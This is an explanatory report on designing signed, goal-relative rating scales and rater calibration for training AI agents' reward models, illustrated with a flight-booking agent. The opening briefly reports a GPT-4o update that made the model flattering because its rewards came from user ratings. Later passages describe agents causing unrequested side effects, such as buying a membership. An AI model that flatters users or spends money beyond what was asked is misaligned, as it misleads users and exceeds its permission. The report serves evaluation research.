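Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update from ChatGPT because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update included other changes, so the ratings were probably not the only cause. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user got sound advice or enjoyed the praise. A rater who has read the goal "find out whether this business plan will work" has a reason to mark empty praise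 down, although a user rating their own conversation might still reward it.

### Four meanings of zero

Raters who agree on the goal can still score against different baselines. Zero could mean no progress since the last step, the same result as doing nothing, the agent's usual performance, or a minimally acceptable result.

To see the difference, return to the goal of a refundable flight to Madrid for under $400, and suppose we could measure how well each result serves the user on a scale from 0 to 10. The non-refundable ticket is worth 0, no booking is worth 4, the refundable $430 ticket is worth 5, and the refundable $385 ticket is worth 9. A score is then

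score = worth of the result − worth of the zero point

If no booking is the zero point, this gives the scores from the start of the report: −4, 0, +1 and +5. Now suppose the agent has the $385 fare in its basket, ready to pay, but swaps it for the $430 fare and buys that.

| What 0 stands for | The zero point in this case | Its worth | Score for buying the $430 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| No progress since the last step | The $385 fare is in the basket | 7 | −2 |
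| The result of doing nothing | The user has no booking | 4 | +1 |
| The agent's usual performance | Half the time it buys a non-refundable ticket, and half the time it books nothing | 2 | +3 |
| A minimally acceptable result | The worst booking the user would still accept | 6 | −1 |

Each of the four scores is correct relative to its own zero point. But if one rater measures from doing nothing and another from a minimally acceptable result, they will give +1 and −1 even though they agree fully about the booking. Their average, 0, is wrong for either zero point. A developer who knows which zero point each rater used can convert one score into the other by adding or subtracting 2, but otherwise the difference looks like noise.

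Scoring relative to doing nothing is the best way to separate harm from failure, but raters need to know what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. If every Madrid flight is about to sell out, doing nothing leaves the user with no way to travel, so the $430 ticket should score higher than +1.

A minimally acceptable result is a better zero point for deciding whether to release an agent, because a positive average then means that its typical work is good enough. But booking nothing would then score −2, so a negative score would no longer mean that the agent did damage. The non-refundable ticket would score −6, which is off the scale.

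Scoring progress since the last step works for individual actions but not for finished outputs, which have no previous step. Scoring against the agent's usual performance is useful when the aim is to improve the agent, but the zero point shifts whenever the agent changes.

### Marking progress and regress

Judging an agent by its progress since the last step has been tried on a large scale. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained agents in a simulated house. A person gave an agent instructions such as "take the tissue roll and put it on the bathtub", and raters later watched the recording. They marked moments when the agent got closer to the current goal and moments when it made a mistake or did something irrelevant. The raters made 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 five-minute episodes,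 or about 14 per episode.

Like the goal-relative rating, this method has people judge one attempt at a time against a stated goal, using positive and negative marks. But the marks don't vary in size, so finishing a task counts the same as picking up the right object, and dropping a cup counts the same as ruining the whole attempt.

Abramson and colleagues thought comparing whole episodes would be too hard, because two open-ended interactions can involve different rooms, conversations and tasks. They compared moments within one episode instead. If a rater made only positive marks between two moments, the reward model learned to score the later one higher, using the Bradley-Terry formula with two moments in place of two outputs. If all the marks were negative, it learned to score the later one lower. They left out pairs with both kinds of mark between them. If there were no marks, training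 pushed the two scores towards each other, so an unmarked stretch counted as zero progress, whether nothing important had happened or the rater had missed a mistake.

They also used the fact that a judgement depends on the goal. For a third of the training episodes, they created a negative example by swapping either the instruction or the agent's words with those from another episode. An agent that correctly puts a duck on a shelf is almost certainly failing if the instruction is now to count the bananas. Swapping instructions produces negative examples without extra rating, but only obvious ones.

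The reward at each step was U(next moment) − U(this moment), where U is the reward model's score for a moment. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score. If the agent picks up the duck and then drops it, the gain and loss should roughly cancel.

Abramson and colleagues first trained an agent to imitate people, then trained it further with both imitation and these rewards. In live tests, people judged 89% of its interactions successful, which is about 92–93% of people's success rate in the same role. It did significantly better than the agent trained only by imitation, and about twice as well on a test of placing one object next to another. In preliminary experiments, predicting the marks themselves and using +1, 0 and −1 directly as rewards also improved on imitation, but by much less.

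The results show that people's marks of progress can train a capable agent, but they provide little evidence about whether raters agree, because most episodes had only one rater. Abramson and colleagues also warn that judging moment by moment could make an agent short-sighted. Cancelling a poor booking to make room for a better one looks like a backward step, so an agent might learn to avoid it even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

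*CUARewardBench* (2025), a Youtu-Agent Team benchmark covering agents that operate a computer, avoids this problem in theory by defining progress as a change in the chance of eventual success. A step is correct if it makes success more likely, incorrect if it makes success less likely, and redundant if the chance stays the same. Cancelling the poor booking would count as correct if it made a good one more likely.

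The annotators found redundant steps much harder to identify reliably than incorrect ones, and largely left them out. They labelled 182 good steps and 164 bad ones, concentrating on steps that mattered to the result. The difficulty of identifying redundant steps is a problem for a scale with a zero in the middle, because many of an agent's steps belong at zero. For example, opening the page with the fare conditions is useful only if the agent hasn't already read them, and the rater may not know whether it has.

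### When zero moves with the agent

People sometimes rate an agent relative to its usual performance without being asked to. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), participants on Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green squares. After each step, they moved a slider between −50 and +50. Positive values stood for praise and treats, negative values for scolding and a mild electric shock, and the midpoint was labelled "Do Nothing".

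The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, depending on the group, the dog crossed the green squares, took a safe but slow route, or took the shortest safe route. In the third round, every group saw the slow route. The first step of that round was identical for everyone, and the table shows the feedback on that step.

| What the dog did in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
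|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| Took the slow route | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

Only people who had seen the dog do worse praised the step. On a scale from −5 to +5, the means would be about +1, −2 and −1. The goal, the situation and the action were the same, so raters' expectations of the dog must have changed the sign.

MacGlashan and colleagues model this feedback with a quantity called the advantage:

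A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the expected total reward from situation s if the agent behaves as usual, and Q(s, a) is the expected total if it takes action a first. The advantage is positive when the action has a higher expected reward than the agent's usual behaviour. With the worths from the flight example, an agent that nearly always buys the non-refundable ticket has V close to 0, so buying the $430 ticket scores about +5. Once the agent nearly always buys the $385 ticket, V is close to 9 and the $430 ticket scores about −4. The $385 ticket then scores about 0, although it is exactly what the user wanted.

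Under the model, people who had already seen the slow route twice should have given it about 0, because it matched the dog's usual performance, but their mean was −18.3. Perhaps they also compared the route with the ideal one, or were punishing the dog for failing to improve. The experimenters had also told participants how good the dog was and asked them to train it, which may encourage this kind of feedback more than asking for a score would.

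MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH, a learning method that treats each piece of feedback as an estimate of the advantage and makes the rated action more or less likely accordingly. They used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can learn suboptimal behaviour even from advantage feedback. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for advantages, ordinary rewards and feedback about which policy to follow.

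A moving zero is a problem for a developer who wants stable scores. If raters work on the booking agent for six months while it improves, their score for the same $430 ticket could fall from +3 to −2 even though their idea of a good booking hasn't changed. The training data would then contain contradictory scores. It should help to tell raters exactly what 0 means, hide which version of the agent produced each output, and mix in outputs from older versions.

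The slider's "Do Nothing" label described what the trainer would do, which was to neither reward nor punish the dog. On a goal-relative scale, raters could easily read the same words as meaning that the agent did nothing. "The user is no better or worse off than if the agent had not acted" is longer but harder to misread. A misplaced zero can confuse raters, and it can also teach an agent to go round in circles.

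### Judging the outcome or the decision

Even with a clear goal and a clear zero, raters can disagree about whether to score the outcome or the quality of the decision. Suppose the booking agent could buy the $385 ticket now but waits a day. There is a 10% chance that the fare drops to $300, a result worth 10, and a 90% chance that the flight sells out and the user gets nothing, a result worth 4. The fare drops, and the agent buys the ticket. A rater who scores the outcome gives the attempt +5. But waiting was worth only 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 on average, against 9 for buying at once, so a rater who scores the decision should give it about −4.

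Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, investigated which of these people have in mind when they compare short clips of behaviour. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues propose that people prefer the clip with less regret, which is the sum over its steps of

V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

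V\* is the expected total reward if the agent acts as well as possible from now on, and Q\* is the expected total if it takes action a first and then acts as well as possible. In one example, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In another clip, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The car about to crash ranks higher by the sum of rewards, because only the scrape has reduced the reward so far, but the car that escaped ranks higher by regret.

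Regret is zero for the best available decision. That decision would be a poor zero point for a signed scale, because no decision could score above zero.

To test the two theories, Knox and colleagues taught people the rewards in a simple delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. Regret predicted their choices modestly better than summed rewards did. The regret model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 57% (average loss 0.57), compared with 54% (0.62) for summed rewards and 50% (0.69) for guessing.

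The experiment shows that people consider where a clip leaves the agent as well as the rewards collected so far. Because the game had no element of chance, the experiment doesn't show whether they would mark down a lucky gamble. The distinction matters for training because a developer may mistake judgements of decisions for rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of that mistake.

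One solution is to tell people which one to judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this in the same delivery game, with nine people per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people's preferences towards summed rewards by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on how closely their preferences followed regret.

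When the researchers added chance to the game, with ten people per group, they asked the decision-making question again and tried a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither question significantly moved people in the intended direction. The new one moved them significantly towards regret, although the researchers had written it to encourage a different way of judging.

Training people worked better than changing the wording. People who learned to calculate either summed rewards or regret followed that measure much more closely in the same game. Training in summed rewards still had an effect when people moved to a new game, but training in regret didn't. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired people out, and note that untrained people already followed regret fairly closely.

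These groups were small and the participants compared clips, so the results may not carry over exactly to ratings, but they suggest that a sentence in the instructions isn't enough. A developer could add a few lucky gambles and unlucky but sensible choices to the practice items and check that raters score them as intended.

### How a stated goal can fail

If the goal is vague, raters will still apply different criteria. Given the goal "find a good flight to Madrid", one rater will score the price and another the arrival time. Pitis and colleagues found that more specific contexts were more useful to reward models. Their best model predicted the intended preference 98.5% of the time from a short criterion, 96.2% from a description of the situation, and 80.3% from a general profile of the user. GPT-4 Turbo supplied the preference labels for the profiles, so the 80.3% measures agreement with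 another model, not with people. Still, a general profile of the user seems to be a weak substitute for a statement of what they want.

The stated goal should include whatever raters would otherwise have to guess, such as whether $400 is a hard limit and whether a refund matters more than the price. Raters also need a way to say they can't judge. Knox and colleagues offered "can't tell" as an answer and excluded those responses from their analysis. When behaviour is rated against a goal and many raters answer "can't tell", the goal probably needs rewriting.

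Raters may also score the goal instead of the output. Someone who thinks weekend flights are bad for the climate might give −3 to an agent that booked one perfectly. Or if a user asks for a refundable flight to Madrid for under $20 and the agent correctly reports that there isn't one, a rater who gives −5 because the user has no ticket is blaming the agent for an impossible request. *CUARewardBench* leaves out tasks that its source benchmark marked as infeasible, but a developer can't prevent real users from making such requests. Asking about the goal separately, as *OSWorld-Pro* does, gives raters somewhere else to record their objection.

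Raters may be more tempted to score the goal when they know their answers will train a system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who knew this sometimes overrode their own judgements to teach the system norms they wanted it to have. A rater who would normally give the weekend booking +5 might give it −3 to discourage flying.

Reward models' scores may barely depend on the stated goal. Pitis and colleagues took requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and added an instruction that asked for bad examples and higher ratings for poor responses. A model that followed the instruction would have disagreed with people's original preferences most of the time. UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, agreed with them 77.1% of the time without the instruction and 71.9% with it. By contrast, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 72.0%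 to 39.3%. Newer models may do better, and a developer can easily check by having a reward model score the same outputs with the goal reversed.

Another failure is harm that the goal doesn't mention. The agent might book the right flight for $385 but sign the user up for a $90 annual membership to get that fare. The goal doesn't forbid this, so a literal-minded rater gives +5. In *CUARewardBench*, an attempt succeeds only if it does what the instruction asked and causes no harmful side effects, which the benchmark defines as unintended changes to the computer that someone would have to correct. Extra clicks that change nothing don't count as harmful. DeepMind's raters had a similar rule. If the instruction was to put a duck on a shelf, they gave a negative mark for knocking over other objects.

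A single score from −5 to +5 can hide side effects even when raters notice them. If raters take 4 points off a booking because the agent bought a membership without permission, the booking gets +1, the same as the harmless $430 ticket. The developer can't tell from the score that one agent needs to stop spending money without permission and the other needs to search more carefully. Recording side effects separately shows this difference and lets the developer, rather than each rater, decide how heavily to weigh the harm.

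Finally, a score may no longer be correct if the goal is reworded. If "under $400" becomes "around $400", the $430 ticket's score could reasonably rise from +1 to +3, although +1 was correct for the original goal. Rewording that keeps the meaning, such as replacing "refundable" with "a ticket I can return for a full refund", shouldn't change the score, but it may still change the one a reward model gives. GPT-4 Turbo picked the intended response 90.1% of the time when Pitis and colleagues gave it a criterion, but only 74.8% of the time when they described a situation that called for the same response. People's accuracy hardly changed, so the descriptions contained enough information to identify the intended response.

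A developer should therefore store the exact wording of the goal with every score, and collect new ratings for a sample of outputs whenever the goal's meaning changes. It is also worth checking that the reward model's scores stay almost the same when a goal is rephrased without changing its meaning, and that the scores of good outputs fall when the goal is replaced with an unrelated one.

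## Building the scale: sign, number of steps, labels and anchors

Once raters know the goal and what 0 means, the developer has to design the rating scale. Its layout affects the scores because people use the printed numbers as a clue to what the question means.

### What a minus sign does to the answers

The best-known evidence comes from a 1988 survey reported in *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991). Interviewers asked 1,032 German adults how successful they had been in life and showed them a ladder of eleven steps, from "not at all successful" at the bottom to "extremely successful" at the top. For some people, chosen at random, the steps ran from 0 to 10, and for the others from −5 to +5.

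| Answer | Scale from 0 to 10 | Scale from −5 to +5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below the middle step | 14% | 4% |
| On the middle step | 20% | 9% |
| Above the middle step | 63% | 85% |
| Undecided | 3% | 2% |
| Mean, with the bottom step counted as 0 | 6.4 | 7.3 |

When people rated their success in life, the share of answers at or below the midpoint was 34% when the scale started at 0 and 13% when it started at −5. Schwarz and colleagues think people read the bottom label, "not at all successful", as an absence of success when it was numbered 0 and as outright failure when it was numbered −5. Someone whose life had gone all right, without triumphs or disasters, would then belong near the bottom of the scale starting at 0 but in the middle of the one starting at −5.

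People might also be embarrassed to give themselves a negative number. To test this, Schwarz and colleagues gave 101 students an anonymous questionnaire about either their own success or their parents'. The signed scale raised the mean rating from 5.96 to 7.38 for the students' own success and from 7.04 to 8.13 for their parents'. Embarrassment should matter less when people rate someone else, so it is probably not the main cause, although students may also be protective of their parents. Later survey experiments found the same reluctance to choose zero or a negative number.

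The label for −5 has to name the opposite of success, such as "works strongly against the goal". If the label is "does not serve the goal", it also describes a booking agent that books nothing, and a literal-minded rater could give that agent −5.

Schwarz and colleagues recommend signed numbers for a quality that runs between two opposites, and numbers from 0 upwards for the amount of a single thing. *SOTOPIA*, the role-play benchmark, follows this pattern in most of its scores. A conversation can improve or damage a relationship, so the relationship score runs from −5 to +5, as does the score for financial and material benefits. Leaking a secret can only do harm, so the score for secrets runs from −10 to 0. But the score for progress towards the agent's goal runs only from 0 to 10. Serving a goal and working against it are opposites, so a scale that rates behaviour against a goal should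 be signed.

A developer can't convert ratings from 0 to 10 into ratings from −5 to +5 by subtracting 5. In the German survey, subtracting 5 would give the group that used the 0 to 10 scale a mean of +1.4, while the group that used the signed scale averaged +2.3.

The sign also affects how people interpret the scores. In a third experiment, 22 students read another person's answers and guessed at the facts behind them. When the person had rated their satisfaction with their health at −4 on the signed scale, the students guessed 2.2 visits to the doctor in the past month. When the rating was the equivalent 1 on the scale from 0 to 10, they guessed 1.0. A team reading an evaluation could likewise take a −4 more seriously than a 1 out of 10.

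When nearly every output is good, raters use only the positive half of a signed scale. The scores then vary less, which can lower reliability because small real differences between outputs disappear. Schwarz and colleagues report that the standard deviation fell from 1.03 to 0.56 with the signed scale, but the percentages they publish imply standard deviations of about 1.8 and 1.6, so the drop was probably much smaller.

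### What a zero can hide

Market researchers sometimes use the Stapel scale, which runs from −5 to +5 but has no 0, so every rating has to be positive or negative. Goal-relative ratings should include a 0. Without one, if an agent books nothing, the rater would have to call it slightly helpful or slightly harmful, and the agent would learn from a difference that doesn't exist.

Some people choose the midpoint to avoid giving a negative answer, according to a finding cited in *How scales influence user rating behaviour in recommender systems* (Cena, Gena and colleagues, 2017). But removing the midpoint pushes neutral people up or down, depending on the subject. A rater who finds −1 too harsh for a small nuisance may give 0, so the instructions should include an example of something mildly harmful that deserves −1.

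The larger difficulty is that people can choose 0 for quite different reasons.

| What happened | Why the rater chose 0 |
|---|---|
| The agent booked nothing | The user is no better or worse off |
| The agent booked the right flight but cancelled the user's hotel | The help and the harm seem to cancel out |
| The agent sent a list of museums in Madrid | The output has nothing to do with the goal |
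| The agent bought a $385 ticket, but the record doesn't show whether it is refundable | The rater can't tell whether the booking is good or terrible |

A 0 is a fair score for the missing booking and for the list of museums. It may also be fair for the booking with the cancelled hotel, if the rater records the side effect separately. A 0 is wrong for the $385 ticket with unknown conditions, because the right score is probably either +5 or −4 and the rater doesn't know which.

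Suppose 20 people rate that ticket. Twelve can open the fare conditions, see that the ticket is refundable and give +5. The other eight can't open them, so they give 0. The average is 12 × 5 / 20 = 3, so a reward model would learn that the booking is mediocre, although everyone who could check the conditions gave it +5.

A "cannot judge" option prevents this. It should be a button set apart from the row of numbers, so that it doesn't look like another score. Raters who choose it should be asked for a reason, because missing information, an unclear goal and a lack of expertise need different remedies.

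Throwing these cases away would be risky. If the agent tends to skip the fare conditions when it buys bad tickets, deleting every booking that raters couldn't judge would remove many of its worst purchases from the data. Sending those bookings to someone who can look up the conditions costs more but avoids this bias. The developer should also watch how often each rater presses the button, because raters can use it to avoid hard decisions.

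### How many steps

An eleven-point scale is at the upper end of what researchers usually recommend. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, had 149 people, most of them students, rate a shop or restaurant they had been to. Everyone rated the same five aspects of the service on eleven different scales, in random order. Ten of the scales had between 2 and 11 numbers to circle, and on the last, people wrote any number from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the questionnaire again.

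The table shows some of the results. The second column shows the correlation between people's first and second answers, where 1 is perfect. The other two columns show how people rated each scale, out of 100.

| Number of steps | Correlation on retest | Easy to use | Let them express their feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 78.6 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 81.4 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 83.7 | 63.7 |
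| 7 | 0.93 | 82.3 | 69.0 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 81.0 | 72.9 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 83.2 | 76.0 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 76.7 | 73.1 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 74.1 | 79.3 |

In Preston and Colman's study, scales with two, three or four steps did worst. Eleven steps gave a significantly higher correlation than three, and the small drop from nine steps to eleven could be due to chance. They recommend seven, nine or ten steps, partly because people found eleven harder to use. But the formula they used to convert the ratings implies that their eleven-point scale ran from 1 to 11, an unusual range with no obvious middle. A scale from −5 to +5 might feel easier to use, but they didn't test this.

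The high correlations don't measure agreement between raters. People rated shops and restaurants of their own choosing, so someone who gives everything high marks would do so both times and push the correlation up. Preston and Colman cite earlier work by Bendig, who found that agreement between raters was about the same with three to nine steps but lower with eleven. They also cite a simulation by Cicchetti and colleagues in which agreement improved up to seven steps and hardly changed after that, even with 100.

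A rough calculation shows why extra steps soon stop helping. Suppose a rater's judgement is off by 1.5 points in a typical case, on a range 10 points wide, and the rater then has to round it to the nearest available step. If the steps are h points apart, rounding adds a variance of about h²/12, so the typical error becomes

√(1.5² + h²/12)

With three steps, the spacing h is 5 points and the error is about 2.1 points. The error falls to 1.6 points with seven steps and 1.5 with eleven. Beyond that, nearly all of the error comes from the rater, and a finer scale can't remove it.

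This seems to favour seven steps, from −3 to +3, which would be simpler. The best argument for eleven is that raters often use only half of a signed scale. If an agent mostly does well, a scale from −3 to +3 leaves only three positive scores to separate a good booking from an excellent one, while a scale from −5 to +5 leaves five. Short scales also did badly in Preston and Colman's study. Fewer steps may still be better when raters are in a hurry. Preston and Colman suggest five or even three in that case, because people find short scales quick to use.

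Medical researchers have reached a similar range for questions about whether a patient has got better or worse. *Responsiveness and minimal important change for the ProFitMap-neck questionnaire*, a study of women with neck and shoulder pain, concludes from earlier work that 7 to 11 points suit such questions best.

Raters can also reach the eleven scores in two steps. They first say whether the output helped, hurt or did neither, then choose a strength from 1 to 5 if it helped or hurt. Telephone interviewers use a similar method, called unfolding, so that people don't have to keep a long scale in mind. Schwarz and colleagues expect unfolded answers to match answers on fully labelled scales better than answers on numbered ones, so a developer shouldn't switch methods halfway through a project.

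### Labels, stars and colours

Labelling every step may make ratings more reliable than labelling only the ends, according to research that Schwarz and colleagues cite. But it is hard to find eleven phrases that people can tell apart. Some medical scales put "a good deal better" next to "a great deal better", and few people could explain the difference. A reasonable compromise is to print all eleven numbers but label only five.

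Cena and colleagues report that full labelling also makes people agree with statements more often and choose the extremes less. A booking agent's average rating could therefore change when the developer labels every point on the scale, even if the agent hasn't changed.

Stars are an alternative familiar from hotel and film ratings, but they suggest an amount of something good. There is no standard way to show damage with them, so one star on a booking task could mean a useless search or a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city. Negative stars would need explaining, because three red stars might look better than one.

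Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, tested how much such choices matter on MovieLens, a site that recommends films. People who had already rated films from one to five stars rated them again on one of three other scales, which Cena and colleagues describe:

- thumbs up or thumbs down
- −3 to +3, with no 0
- half a star to five stars, in half-star steps

The new film ratings correlated well with the old ones, though less strongly on the thumbs scale than on the other two. But the average rating was higher on the thumbs and signed scales. The signed scale had minus signs, no midpoint and one more step than the original stars, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences raised the scores.

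For training data, a shift in the average can matter even if the order stays the same. The obvious way to convert s stars out of five is by proportion:

score = −5 + 10 × (s − 1) / 4

Converting five-star ratings proportionally to the −5 to +5 scale turns one star into −5, so a dull but harmless answer that got one star would count as badly as one that emptied the user's bank account. Turning three stars into 0 and five into +5 seems sensible. In an earlier experiment that Cena and colleagues describe, people rated the same items on several scales, and 40% of the ratings were far from what proportional conversion predicted. It is safer to have people rate a sample of the outputs again on the new scale and fit the conversion to their answers.

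Cosley and colleagues also found that showing people a predicted rating while they rated moved their ratings towards it, even when it was inaccurate. A developer should therefore hide other people's scores and the reward model's score until the rater has answered. Otherwise the reward model would be trained partly on its own predictions. A slider that starts at 0 might similarly pull ratings towards 0, and leaving it untouched would look like a real answer. Eleven buttons with none selected at the start avoid both problems.

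Cena and colleagues cite experiments in which ratings were higher when the two ends of a scale had different hues, and others in which people favoured whichever end was on the left. Red negative buttons and green positive ones might therefore raise the scores. It is safer to use one colour throughout and to keep −5 at the same end in every batch.

### Anchors written before the work

Even with a well-labelled scale, the rater must decide what "serves the goal well" means for a particular flight. An anchor settles this by describing a case and giving its score.

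In 1968, Kiresuk and Sherman proposed Goal Attainment Scaling, a systematic way to write anchors for evaluating mental health programmes. Before treatment starts, someone writes down five possible outcomes for each of a patient's goals. The expected outcome is 0, the better ones are +1 and +2, and the worse ones are −1 and −2. For a patient who wants to leave the house more, 0 might be going out alone once a week, +2 going out every day, and −2 never going out. After treatment, a rater picks the description that fits.

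This scale combines the same three choices as a goal-relative rating, but its zero stands for the expected result. A patient who improves less than expected gets −1 even though the treatment did no harm. Similarly, a useful booking can score below 0 when raters compare it with the agent's usual performance.

Agreement between raters depends on two steps, writing the levels and judging which one was reached. Two therapists may easily agree that a patient now goes out once a week, yet have written very different levels if each had worked alone. High agreement about which level the patient reached doesn't show that the levels were sensible. For AI behaviour, a developer could have two people separately write anchors for the same goals, then compare the scores that raters give with each set.

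The main criticisms of Goal Attainment Scaling also apply to rating AI behaviour. A cautious therapist can get high scores by setting easy levels, and so can a company that writes the anchors for its own agent after seeing what the agent does. Writing the anchors beforehand helps, and having an outsider write them helps more. A patient who already fits the −2 description can't score lower by getting worse, and an agent that gets −5 for buying one bad ticket can't score lower by buying ten. Averaging the scores is also open to Whitfill and Slocum's objection that the steps on a rating scale may not be equal.

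### Signed scales in medicine

Doctors and physiotherapists routinely use signed scales to ask patients whether they have improved. *Global Rating of Change Scales* (Kamper, Maher and Mackay, 2009) reviews these single questions, which are quick to ask and flexible enough for many conditions. One version, used in *Measurement Properties of the Duke Activity Status Index in Arab Patients*, a study of people with heart disease, has the same eleven numbers as the goal-relative rating. On that scale, −5 means "a very great deal worse", 0 means no change and +5 means "a very great deal better".

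That study used the scale to check whether patients' health had stayed the same between two visits, and counted anything from −1 to +1 as stable. The same caution makes sense for AI behaviour, so a developer shouldn't treat a single −1 as proof that the agent did harm, or a single +1 as proof that it helped.

Patients find it hard to judge change separately from how they feel now. In *Global Perceived Effect scales provided reliable assessments of health transition*, Kamper, Ostelo and colleagues (2010) analysed data from 861 people with muscle and joint disorders. The ratings were reliable, but patients' current condition strongly influenced them. Someone who feels well today may report a large improvement even if they felt nearly as well before treatment.

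Raters of AI systems could make a similar mistake when 0 means no progress since the last step. Suppose the booking agent already has a $385 refundable fare in its basket and then opens a page it doesn't need. The situation looks good, so the rater may give +3, but the step achieved nothing and deserves 0. Unlike patients, raters of AI can look at a record of the earlier state instead of remembering it. Showing them the states before and after the step side by side should help.

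### Five anchors for the flight

Here are anchors for the goal "book a refundable flight to Madrid for under $400", with 0 standing for the result of doing nothing.

| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| +5 | The user has a refundable ticket to Madrid for under $400 and nothing to put right |
| +3 | A suitable fare is in the basket, and the user only has to pay |
| 0 | The user has no ticket and has lost nothing |
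| −2 | The user has a refundable ticket to the wrong city and must cancel it |
| −5 | The user has a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city |

Positive scores depend on how much work is left for the user, and negative scores depend on whether the user can undo the damage. The non-refundable ticket to Madrid scores −4, between the last two anchors, because the user can't get the money back but can still fly to the right place.

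The anchors have to be cases that nearly everyone would place in the same order, with examples on both sides of zero, but they don't have to be evenly spaced. The refundable $430 ticket makes a poor anchor until the developer has decided whether $400 is a hard limit. If $400 is only a preference, the ticket can serve as an extra example at +1.

Users make too many different requests for a developer to write five anchors for each one. The developer can instead write general anchors, such as "the user must undo something, and can" for −2, and add specific examples for common tasks such as booking flights and hotels. General wording covers more cases but leaves more to the rater's judgement. To find out how much this reduces agreement, the developer could give one group of raters the general anchors and another the flight anchors, have both score the same flight bookings, and compare how closely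 the raters within each group agree.

Anchors fix what each number means, but different people can still be generous or harsh between them.

### When signed numbers are weights

OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of how well language models answer medical questions, uses signed numbers to weight criteria rather than to rate answers directly. Doctors wrote a list of criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. Positive points are for things a good answer should do, and negative points are for mistakes. A grader decides only whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the largest total an answer could earn.

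For the flight, the list might give 6 points for a ticket to Madrid, 4 for staying under $400 and −8 for a non-refundable ticket. An agent that buys a non-refundable ticket to Madrid for $385 meets all three criteria and scores (6 + 4 − 8) / 10 = 0.2. This score is positive, although the purchase deserves −4 when rated against the goal. Someone set the −8 weight before seeing the result, and it was too small to outweigh two successes that are of little use without a refund.

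A list of criteria is easier to check than a single overall rating, because two people who disagree can see which criterion they disagree on. The grader also doesn't have to decide how much each mistake matters. But whoever chooses the weights does, and it is hard to foresee how the criteria will combine. A rater who judges the whole result can recognise that a cheap ticket to the right city is a bad purchase when the user asked for a refundable one.

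## Correcting for how raters use the scale

Even when two raters use the same anchors, one rater's +3 may mean the same as another's 0. A developer who pools their scores without correcting for this will train the reward model partly on which rater scored each behaviour.

### Habits and how they show

| Habit | What it looks like in the scores |
|---|---|
| Generosity or harshness | The rater's average is above or below other people's on the same outputs |
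| Narrow range | The rater uses only part of the scale, such as 0 to +3 |
| Bunching | Most scores fall on a few favourite numbers, often in the middle or at the ends |
| Influence of the previous item | The same output gets a different score after a terrible one than after a good one |
| Drift over a session | The average rises or falls as the rater works, even with the outputs in random order |

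Some of the best measurements of how raters use a scale come from WMT, a yearly machine translation conference where annotators score competing translation systems from 0 to 100. In 2022 the organisers had every annotator for a given language pair score the same set of up to 100 sentences in the same order, so differences in their scores can't be explained by differences in what they saw.

Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, examined the 17 people who scored translations from English to Japanese. One never gave a score below 52, although most of the others gave some below 25. Another put nearly every score within a few points of 100, 67 or 33. A more extreme annotator scored all 100 sentences between 83 and 87.

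Annotators who bunched their scores did so around the slider's tick marks, both in 2022, when it had seven, and in earlier years, when it had five. The layout therefore causes some of the bunching. Labelling only five of the eleven numbers from −5 to +5 could likewise draw raters towards those five.

These habits seem to last. When Knowles and Lo compared each annotator's scores on the shared set with that annotator's other scores, the range and shape looked much the same. A correction learned from a small set should therefore work on later scores too.

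Neighbouring items have smaller effects, which can move a score towards or away from the neighbours' quality. Annotators gave a sentence a slightly lower score the second time if they had since seen damaged translations of the sentences around it. But *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) found that a translation scored slightly lower when a better translation of the same text was on the screen. Perhaps people let earlier parts of a work influence their rating of the next part, but judge rival versions against each other. If so, raters would score a booking agent's harmless step lower after a bad step.

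The evidence on drift is weaker. Knowles and Lo mention tiredness and growing familiarity with the task as possible causes, but they couldn't tell whether changes between an annotator's sessions came from the annotator or from the translations.

### Offset and stretch

A simple model covers the first two habits:

score = offset + stretch × true quality + noise

The offset is how generous the rater is, and the stretch is how far apart they place outputs of different quality. A perfectly calibrated rater has an offset of 0 and a stretch of 1. Here are two raters who score the same five outputs.

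| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | −4 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +4 | 0 | 2.83 |
| Rater B | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 | 3 | 1.41 |
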